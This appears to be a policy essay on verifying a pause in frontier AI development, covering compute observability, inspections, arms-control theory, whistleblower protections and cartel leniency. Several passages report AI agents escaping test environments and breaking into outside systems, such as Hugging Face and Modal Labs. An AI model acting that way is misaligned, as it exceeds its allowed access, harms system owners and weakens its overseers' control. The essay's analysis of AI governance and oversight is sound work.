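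WANO was slow to make reviews an obligation of membership, doing so only in 2006, 17 years after its founding. The reviews also missed the danger at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011 after a tsunami flooded the plant. Three years earlier, the plant's owner had received an internal estimate that a wave could be far higher than its defences. In Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, said after the accident that the industry had been overconfident, and that WANO had applied the lessons of past accidents to how crews ran reactors but not to how engineers designed them. Japan also had a national regulator, but it was too close to the industry to force the owner to act.

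WANO then widened its reviews to cover company headquarters and began giving each plant a numerical rating. It shows the rating to the plant's chief executive and keeps it confidential (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). Vladimir Asmolov, a former WANO president, had wanted the association to publish its reviews, but its chairman at the time refused, telling Nuclear Engineering International that "People say things differently when they know what they say is public."

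The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) keeps its reviews of power plants secret. That secrecy helps engineers admit mistakes, but it would not reassure a rival government that wanted proof of compliance. WANO's members also have little reason to deceive one another. A safer Chinese reactor does not harm the United States and protects the reputation of American reactors, whereas a Chinese AI developer that secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead. American and Chinese AI companies might use reviews like WANO's to learn how to keep agents from escaping their test environments, but a limit on the speed of development would need inspectors who report to the other side.

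## How visible a company's AI project is compared with a state's

Observability is how much outsiders can learn about a project without its owner's consent, for instance from satellite images, customs records, company accounts or spies. A rival needs inspectors only for what it cannot learn this way. Verification requires consent, because the parties have to agree on who may check what. Companies leave more traces of their buildings and spending than states do, but both can hide what happens inside a data centre.

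### The traces of a frontier project

A frontier project leaves seven main kinds of trace, and a government can suppress most of them on its own territory.

| Trace | Private company | State-run programme at home |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Suppliers and analysts can often identify the buyer | It can buy through front companies, but foreign suppliers keep their own records |
| Power supply | Utilities and permit offices hold records, some of them public | It can classify the records or build its own generators |
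| Construction and heat | Planning files, local news and satellite images show the site | It can close the site and the airspace, but satellites still pass overhead |
| Hiring | Job adverts and professional profiles show who is recruiting | It can assign staff in secret |
| Released products | Anyone who can buy them can test them | It need not release anything |
| Securities filings | Listed companies must publish accounts | It can use a secret budget |
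| Network activity | Customers' traffic crosses other companies' networks | It can keep the work on an isolated network |

A state has least control over the chips it buys abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they use, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Epoch knows less about where the chips are. It has located the buildings that hold about 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites.

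Chip smuggling into China shows how much computing power can escape public notice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power China had. Indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power left no public trace.

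Electricity records are harder to interpret. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A state can also refuse to share its utilities' data, or avoid the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW.

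Analysts looking at satellite images recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A 10 MW AI site fits into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have the kind of cooling towers it needs. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies such images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it caught every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. A government can keep foreign aircraft away from a site but cannot stop satellites from passing over it.

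A state might put its data center somewhere satellites are less useful. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

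Researchers can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would reveal less about an AI project today, because frontier developers already publish little about how they build their models.

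### Reading a one-gigawatt site from outside

Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio uses 691 MW of power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch's researchers estimated its computing power from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and pictures of the cooling equipment.

The number of H100-equivalents that a one-gigawatt site can run depends on the age of its chips, because newer chips do more with the same power. Teague and colleagues put the full draw of 100,000 H100s, including servers and networking, at about 150 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts each, so a gigawatt would run about 670,000 of them. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* projects that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 3.6 million per gigawatt. Scher and Thiergart report that performance per watt rises about 1.6 times a year. At that rate,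 chips would take about three and a half years to improve from the first figure to the second, so 3.6 million is reasonable for a site filled with current chips. That is well above the roughly two million that Epoch's smuggling estimate implies for the whole of China at the end of 2025.

No government could expect to hide a site like this from satellites, since it is a hundred times larger than the smallest sites that Clymer's program reliably detected. But power estimates based on cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of two, so an analyst might estimate the site's power at anywhere from 0.5 to 2 gigawatts. If the analyst also doesn't know whether the chips are old or new, the site's computing capacity could be anywhere from about 330,000 H100-equivalents to more than 7 million. Permits and suppliers' records could narrow that range for a company's site, but a state could withhold them.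 The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends checking such documents against satellite images, because neither permits nor company statements are reliable enough alone.

Even a perfect count of the chips would not show what they were being used for. A data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Better chips also make it easier to hide computing power. A 10 MW site could hold about 10,000 H100s, or current chips equivalent to 36,000 H100s, and would look the same either way.

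### Estimates of what a state could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. They cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 if a state is trying to hide them, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also make a rough estimate, based on the number of chips that nobody can trace, that the largest possible hidden cluster would have around a million chips.

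The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has estimated how much computing power China could hide under a proposed agreement with the United States to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group estimates with 80% confidence that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China competently diverts chips starting one year before the agreement, and that the United States carries out its own part competently. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal, and a reader quotes the estimate under *Additional research for Plan A*.

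The group's median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. With current chips, that much hardware would draw about 400 MW. To keep every site under 10 MW, China would have to spread the hardware over about 40 sites and train across all of them. The project would have less than 1% of the 200 million H100-equivalents that the group's scenario assumes for the start of 2029. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, report its claim that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That claim depends on how many software advances reach the covert project, and software leaves far fewer traces than hardware. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

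Neither estimate gives q, the chance of catching a cheat in time. Several weak methods could together produce a high q. If four methods each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a project in time, the combined chance would be 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). That would be just enough to deter cheating in the earlier example, where a cheat stood to gain 900 and lose 300. However, a state that moves a project into a tunnel on a military base defeats several methods at once, so the real chance would be lower than 76%.

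### How the parties could check one another

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight verification proposals and divided the work into three jobs: monitoring the chips in declared data centres, making sure that new chips go only to those centres, and finding hidden chips. Most of the proposals concentrate on the first job, although the third is the most likely to fail as developers need less computing power to build a dangerous model.

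*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors compare declared data centres with their building plans, as nuclear inspectors do with the sites they visit. This would help rule out secret rooms full of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that copies all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre and stores a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors could later ask the owner to show that its declared work produces the same codes. They could then catch undeclared work without reading all the traffic, but only at sites they already know about.

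Ordinary inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as ready to use, but rates the strictest auditing, designed to catch owners who actively deceive inspectors, as not yet feasible. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first verification hardware for the AI Futures Project's plan would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop governments.

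A limit on research is harder to check than a limit on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared organisations that do risky work.

Companies in one country could start sooner. The Washington think tank IFP argued in August that the United States may be able to enforce limits on its own developers without new verification technology, by threatening legal action. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests two possible limits. A developer might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. Or it might be allowed to use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier, a longer wait than Anthropic's 14 days. Auditors with the same access as employees would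 check the records. For the nine-month rule, they would also have to judge which of a model's tasks count as AI research.

### Why inspections can make an agreement impossible

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states often can't agree on arms control, even when both would benefit and inspectors could catch cheating, because inspectors who learn enough to confirm compliance may also learn enough to threaten the state they are inspecting.

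In their model, a state that arms in secret has a chance λ of succeeding in each period, and monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. Let S be the most that the other side can offer for compliance, g what the state gains by succeeding rather than being punished, and k the cost of trying. A cheat loses S if it is caught or if it succeeds, since success becomes public at once. Leaving out the discount for future periods, which matters little when periods are short, the state will comply if

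[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λg − k.

The faster a secret project can succeed, the more closely the other side has to watch it. With S = 20, g = 60 and k = 1, τ must be at least 17% if secret arming has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, and at least 79% if the chance is 30%.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Under their security requirement, the monitoring side must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If satellites and spies provide enough information, the two sides can make a "closed" deal without inspections. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, which is possible only if some level of access satisfies both requirements.

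Iraq's experience after the 1991 Gulf War fits the argument. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through espionage, but did not manage to limit armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. To see how broadly the argument applies, Coe and Vaynman chose arms races that differ widely in period, weapons and the states involved. These account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Some earlier scholars had instead seen domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control.

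Outsiders can find a large data centre and estimate its size, as they can with a warship. But an inspector must go inside to learn whether a training run is allowed, and the same building may hold model weights, customers' data and military work. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones and it is spread widely through both the armed forces and the economy. AI meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be a bigger problem for more secretive states, so China would probably find them more threatening than the United States would.

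Devices that store only hashes would ease the problem at declared sites but would do little at suspected hidden ones. There, an inspector might have to enter a tunnel or a military base to find out whether it contains any chips.

Governments may have to rely partly on spying, as they did with warships. A 2025 report found every new American AI data centre exposed to Chinese spies, according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Such poor security lets rivals steal models, but it might also let China see whether American companies were keeping a promise. The security work Anthropic did during its six-week delay protects its models but also makes the company harder for a foreign government to observe.

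### Trade secrets between companies

Companies also risk losing secrets to inspectors. RAND researchers warn that ideas for better algorithms can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and they estimate that such ideas roughly triple effective computing power each year. An inspector who passed on a year's worth of them could help a rival as much as tripling its hardware would. The AI Futures Project expects the fear of leaks to affect its own plan. If developers had to publish all the code behind their safety research, they might leave out their best code, which would make the research less useful.

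Companies can verify that a rival has stopped training with less risk of exposing secrets than states can, mainly because they can hire an outsider whom both sides trust. An auditor such as METR can confirm to a rival that training has stopped without revealing how the training worked. A company can sue an auditor who leaks, but a government has no court in which to sue a foreign inspector. A rival company also can't use what it learns to plan a military strike. Much of this advantage disappears between an American and a Chinese company, however, because each would suspect that the other's government was receiving the same information.

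### What companies manage to hide

Outsiders can learn a lot about an AI company's products, but much less about its unreleased models. In April, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. IFP points out that American law requires developers to reveal little about how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, or how much of their research AI does.

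*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company could keep even a period of rapid AI self-improvement secret. The essay considers the objections that the company might need customer data to train its models, that foreign spies would probably find out, and that employees might talk. These are good reasons to doubt the secret would last for years, but a few months might be enough. Anyone counting the company's chips would see nothing unusual, since the same data centres would do the work.

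The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence of how little outsiders can see of a company's AI project. If nobody outside Anthropic noticed when it stopped training that summer, they would not have noticed if it had secretly resumed.

The escapes from test environments became public sooner, but mostly because the developers chose to report them:

- IFP dates the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and Modal Labs to July, so the company's announcement on 21 July came within three weeks. It is less clear whether OpenAI or one of the hacked companies noticed first. IFP says that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.
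- In the Claude Mythos 5 incident, outside testers from the UK's AI Security Institute were running the test, and the report followed in late July. The date of the test is unclear, so the delay is too.
- Anthropic disclosed four other break-ins between 30 July and 9 September, which it reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its models had entered real systems during tests that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. The announcements came over six weeks, but it is not clear how long after each break-in Anthropic discovered it.

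This is a fairly good record for companies that mostly had no clear duty to disclose what happened. But these models reached other people's computers, and the owners might have found the intrusion and made it public. A company that secretly broke a pause would leave no such evidence on anyone else's machines.

### What states fail to hide

States also can't hide as much as they might like. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images revealed that China was building fields of missile silos in its western deserts. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* notes that the company that supplied the images operates more than 200 satellites and claims to photograph all of the Earth's land every day.

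The Chinese army also buys from private suppliers, which leaves records. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the army published over three years, and finds that the army was acquiring advanced American chips. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), produced partly by a company that sells intelligence, identified 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres. At least 88 of them had documented ties to the army, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions.

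Records like these are more reliable evidence of a programme's existence than of its size. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the question as still unanswered and tries to answer it by counting every chip China could have obtained. An American state programme would depend on contractors too, since private companies build the country's frontier models and own most of its data centres.

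The largest state projects would be the hardest to hide. Epoch's 27 million H100-equivalents would use more electricity than New York City does on average, so a government that wanted secrecy would need a much smaller project. China's dependence on foreign chips makes even a smaller project easier to trace, but that dependence may not last. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. However, a Chinese factory could operate openly and still supply a secret data centre, unless foreign inspectors counted the chips as they left.

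## Whistleblowers in companies and informants in secret state programs

Outsiders seem to have missed Anthropic's training pause in the summer of 2026, but the people running the training must have known about it. A company that secretly broke a pause would need many employees to do the work and say nothing. A state with a covert project has the same problem, but it has harsher ways to keep people quiet.

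Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational Dissidence*, define whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing its illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. People who resign in public announce that they are leaving and why, but may reveal nothing secret. Leaking means passing on confidential information without permission, whatever the motive. Espionage usually means passing secrets to a foreign government. These categories overlap, since a scientist who tells a rival state about an illegal weapons programme is both a whistleblower and, to their own government, a spy.

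### What a company insider risks

AI companies commonly require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, and can fire or sue those who break them. Employees may also own valuable shares in the company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved conduct that was not yet illegal.

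Foreign employees have more to lose, because someone on an American H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI, so a whistleblower may also worry about a spouse's job. But AI researchers are in demand, and a rival company may hire a fired whistleblower.

### What the law protects

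California's SB 53 has the most specific protections in the United States. Any employee may report a violation of the law to a government agency or a superior, and the employer may not retaliate. Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a danger that breaks no law, provided it comes from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear who counts as responsible staff. They might include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team.

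An employee who sues has a fairly good chance of proving retaliation. According to the statute as published by FindLaw, the employee need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

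The penalties are weak. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also claim damages. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, even though AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments weakened safeguards the law's critics had wanted. The word "illusion" in the title seems too strong, because the law made many more safety problems reportable.

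The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, protects more people. It covers contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, along with relatives who could face retaliation at work. A whistleblower may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the report has to concern a breach of the Act, and the Act may not cover models that a company keeps in-house. The directive also works through the national laws of member states, so it would protect an engineer in Dublin more reliably than one in San Francisco.

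No U.S. federal law yet protects AI employees in particular. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five co-sponsors from both parties, would protect them when they report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave it a better chance of a vote. The full House and a Senate committee had passed versions of the bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The whistleblower protections do not appear to have become law by early December.

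The bill would still leave gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill would protect a report of danger only if the company had failed "to appropriately respond". A company could answer a complaint by pointing to almost any response it had made. The bill also has no specific provisions on unvested shares or visas, and would not protect people who go to the press. Staff of outside evaluators such as METR might have no protection either, because they don't work for the developer they are inspecting.

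### Would breaking a pause count?

A company that breaks a purely voluntary pause breaks no law, so an employee who reported it would usually have no protection. A few details could change this:

- If the developer had written the pause into its published safety framework, breaking it would violate SB 53, and any employee could report it. The company could rewrite the framework first, but publishing the change would reveal its plans.
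- If the pause appeared only in an essay or a social media post, breaking it would not in itself be reportable. But SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to be pausing while it trained a model might well break that rule.
- If the European Commission had made the pause binding under the AI Act, breaking it would be an infringement that the EU directive covers.

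The federal bill covers only violations of federal law, so it would not help an employee who reported a breach of the framework. The employee could instead argue that the new training was dangerous, but would need evidence about the model as well as about the broken promise.

Even a protected report might not reach the companies that need it. SB 53 protects employees who go to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect those who tell a competitor, and the attorney general has no duty to pass the report on to competitors. Rivals that were still pausing could lose months of progress while the attorney general's office considered the complaint.

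The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 protects employees who report criminal antitrust violations to the federal government or to a superior. If prosecutors regarded a private agreement between competitors to pause AI development as a crime, an employee who reported the agreement could have more federal protection than one who reported that the company had broken it.

### A resignation at Anthropic

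Jacob Coxon had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 he resigned in a social media post, accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, dates the post to 7 September, while Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, dates the resignation to 8 September. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

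Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. However, Nolan reports that executives at both companies have defended their work by arguing that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time.

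Coxon's evidence was mostly his own judgement of two companies. He did not expose a hidden breach, and much of what he said was familiar, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. But within a week the leaders of four frontier developers had endorsed a slower pace, and members of Congress were begging the House Speaker to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI, according to Berkowitz. It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused, because the summer's hacks had already alarmed people and elections were less than two months away.

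### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to conduct an independent audit.

OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a public statement on 9 October, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not publish the specific reasons for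 them.

The researchers gave a different account in a joint letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three denied leaking to The Information concerns about monitoring the company's Astra model.

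Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the evidence. A company has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and the three could be wrong about OpenAI's motives. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, an employee who saw colleagues escorted out without a public explanation might well decide to keep quiet. That is also a problem for embedded evaluators, who depend on what staff tell them. SB 53 would not clearly protect someone who told METR's evaluators about a broken pause, because METR is neither a public authority nor an employee's superior.

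### Secrecy inside a state programme

Governments that want to hide a programme can classify it, which makes unauthorised disclosure a crime. Under the American Espionage Act, a person who reveals defence secrets faces up to ten years in prison on each count, and courts have not accepted public interest as a defence. Giving such secrets to a foreign government can be punished by life in prison or death. China also executes people for espionage. In 2016 state television announced that Huang Yu, a computer technician who had sold secret documents abroad, had been sentenced to death. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen of the CIA's sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012.

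Officials also compartmentalise work, giving each person only the information needed for their task. A technician might replace chips in a data centre every day without knowing what model the chips were training. Most people who worked on the American atomic bomb in the Second World War did not know they were building one.

An American official who discovered that the United States was secretly breaking an AI treaty could lawfully tell an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress, but telling Beijing would be espionage. A company whistleblower can turn to a government with authority over the employer, while an official in a state programme can lawfully report only to the government that broke the treaty. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed in the 1990s that a disarmament treaty should require every state to give its citizens the right and duty to report violations to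 an international body. This would help mainly in countries whose courts could protect those citizens from their own government.

### Three secret programmes that came to light

**Soviet biological weapons.** Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He described work on antibiotic-resistant plague at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that the Soviet Union had founded about 16 years earlier. The Soviet Union had since joined a treaty banning biological weapons. Britain and the United States complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, and Soviet officials let British and American experts visit four sites the next year while still denying the programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia never let Western inspectors into its military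 biological laboratories.

**Israeli nuclear weapons.** Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave the Sunday Times in London photographs and a detailed description of the site's underground plant in 1986, about 28 years after construction began. Scientists who examined the material concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had thought. Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome and took him to Israel before the paper published its story. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel kept its weapons and its policy of neither confirming nor denying them. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had not exposed a breach of it.

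**Iranian uranium enrichment.** In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Iran had begun its centrifuge work about 17 years earlier but had been building at Natanz for only a year or two. International inspectors visited in February 2003, and that October Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. Iran resumed enrichment in 2006. Nobody has publicly established who gave the group its information. The source may have been a foreign intelligence agency rather than an insider, and some American officials have said they already knew about the site.

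Rival governments can learn about a secret program much sooner than the public does. The physicist Klaus Fuchs began passing British atomic research to the Soviet Union in 1941 and later passed on research from inside the American bomb project. Successful informants may go undetected for years, so the best-known cases probably make states look better at keeping secrets from one another than they are.

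### The odds that everyone stays silent

A simple model shows how secrecy depends on the number of insiders. Suppose n people know about a breach, and each independently has a probability r of revealing it in any one year. The chance that all of them stay silent for the year is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If each of 1,000 insiders independently has a 0.1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that all of them stay silent that year is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each insider's chance of talking is only 0.01%, the chance of silence rises to about 90%. A government could get the same increase by using compartmentalisation to cut the informed group from 1,000 to 100. If dismissals like those at OpenAI halved each insider's chance of talking from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of a year's silence would rise from 37% to 61%.

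A leak within a year may also come too late. If a secret project needs only three months to gain a lead, the exponent falls to a quarter of its one-year value, and 1,000 people with a yearly r of 0.1% have about a 78% chance of all staying silent. The chance of a leak in time is then about 22%, slightly less than the 25% needed to deter cheating in the earlier example, where a cheat stood to gain 100 and lose 300.

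Nobody knows the value of r, the chance that any one insider exposes a secret in a given year. David Robert Grimes tried to estimate it in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) from three secrets that eventually came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. Using the number of people who might have known and the time before exposure, he got a lowest estimate of about 4 in a million, from PRISM, and a highest of about 245 in a million, from the FBI. With 1,000 insiders, the chance that a secret lasts a year is 99.6% at the lowest rate and 78% at the highest.

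He used only secrets that had come out, which would make his estimate of r too high. His headcounts would have the opposite effect. For PRISM he used about 30,000 people, roughly the NSA's whole staff, but far fewer probably knew of the programme, and a smaller number would give a higher rate. His formula also let the chance that a plot had already come out fall as its members died, which is impossible because an exposure can't be undone. And he had only three cases, all American, so they provide little evidence about China.

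Biopreparat gives a rough comparison. If it had employed 30,000 people throughout the 16 years before Pasechnik defected, his one defection would imply a rate of about 2 per million employees per year. That is close to the low end of Grimes's range, though again many of the employees did not know what the work was for.

The model's assumption of independence may be its biggest weakness, because people watch what happens to colleagues who talk. One person's example can bring others forward, as Coxon's did with Hubinger and Marks, but punishment can silence a whole team. AI company employees also seem unusually willing to speak. More than 1,000 signed the July statement, and Coxon was not the first Anthropic researcher to resign publicly in 2026. But complaining about a race is much easier than revealing a specific secret, so we cannot use these warnings to estimate r for a broken pause.

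### Whether anyone believes a leak

A leak deters cheating only if somebody believes it and acts in time. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the "world is in peril" (Semafor, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'*, 2026). The companies' leaders reached an agreement within days of Coxon's post, but not within days of Sharma's warning. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, complained to his superiors about the Tuskegee study in 1966 and again in 1968. Officials let it continue until he gave the story to the press in 1972.

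Governments have good reason to doubt informants. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and American officials used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion. He later admitted he had made it up. A rival might also plant a false informant to make the other side abandon an agreement. Suppose insiders have a 63% chance of leaking within a year, as in the example with r at 0.1%. If others have a 50% chance of believing them and, if they do, a 50% chance of acting in time, q is only about 16%.

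Authorities can check a leak from a company more easily than one from a secret state program. A regulator can demand records, and an evaluator who already has access to the company's offices and computers can look for the training run. Iranian exiles wrongly described the Natanz site as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Independent analysts used satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant, and inspectors could request a visit under a treaty. Satellite images could not prove a Chinese or American informant's report that a known data centre was secretly training a forbidden model.

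## Leniency and rewards for those who report a breach

Legal protection limits what informants lose, but it doesn't give them a reason to report a breach. Antitrust authorities have tried to provide one. They have much the same trouble detecting violations as a party to a pause, because companies in a cartel fix prices or limit output secretly and leave few outward signs. The authorities' main tool is leniency, which reduces or cancels punishment for the first participant to report a violation. Some governments also pay informants who did nothing wrong.

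### Why the first cartel member to confess does best

The US Department of Justice's *7-3.000*, its manual on criminal antitrust cases, describes two kinds of leniency for companies. A company can get Type A if it confesses before the department has opened an investigation or heard about the cartel from anyone else. It must also come forward promptly after discovering the conduct, cooperate fully and try to compensate the victims. A company does not qualify if it forced others to take part or clearly led or started the cartel. In return, the department does not criminally charge the company or any current directors, officers and employees who cooperate.

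Type B leniency is for companies that don't meet those conditions, usually because an investigation has already begun. Only the first company to qualify can receive it, and the department must not yet have enough evidence to convict that company. The company's executives are no longer guaranteed protection. An individual can also apply alone, before any investigation begins, if the company decides not to report.

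A company whose lawyers have found only some of the evidence can ask for a "marker", which holds its place in line for leniency. While it has the marker, no other member of the cartel can get one, so first place may go to whichever company phones first.

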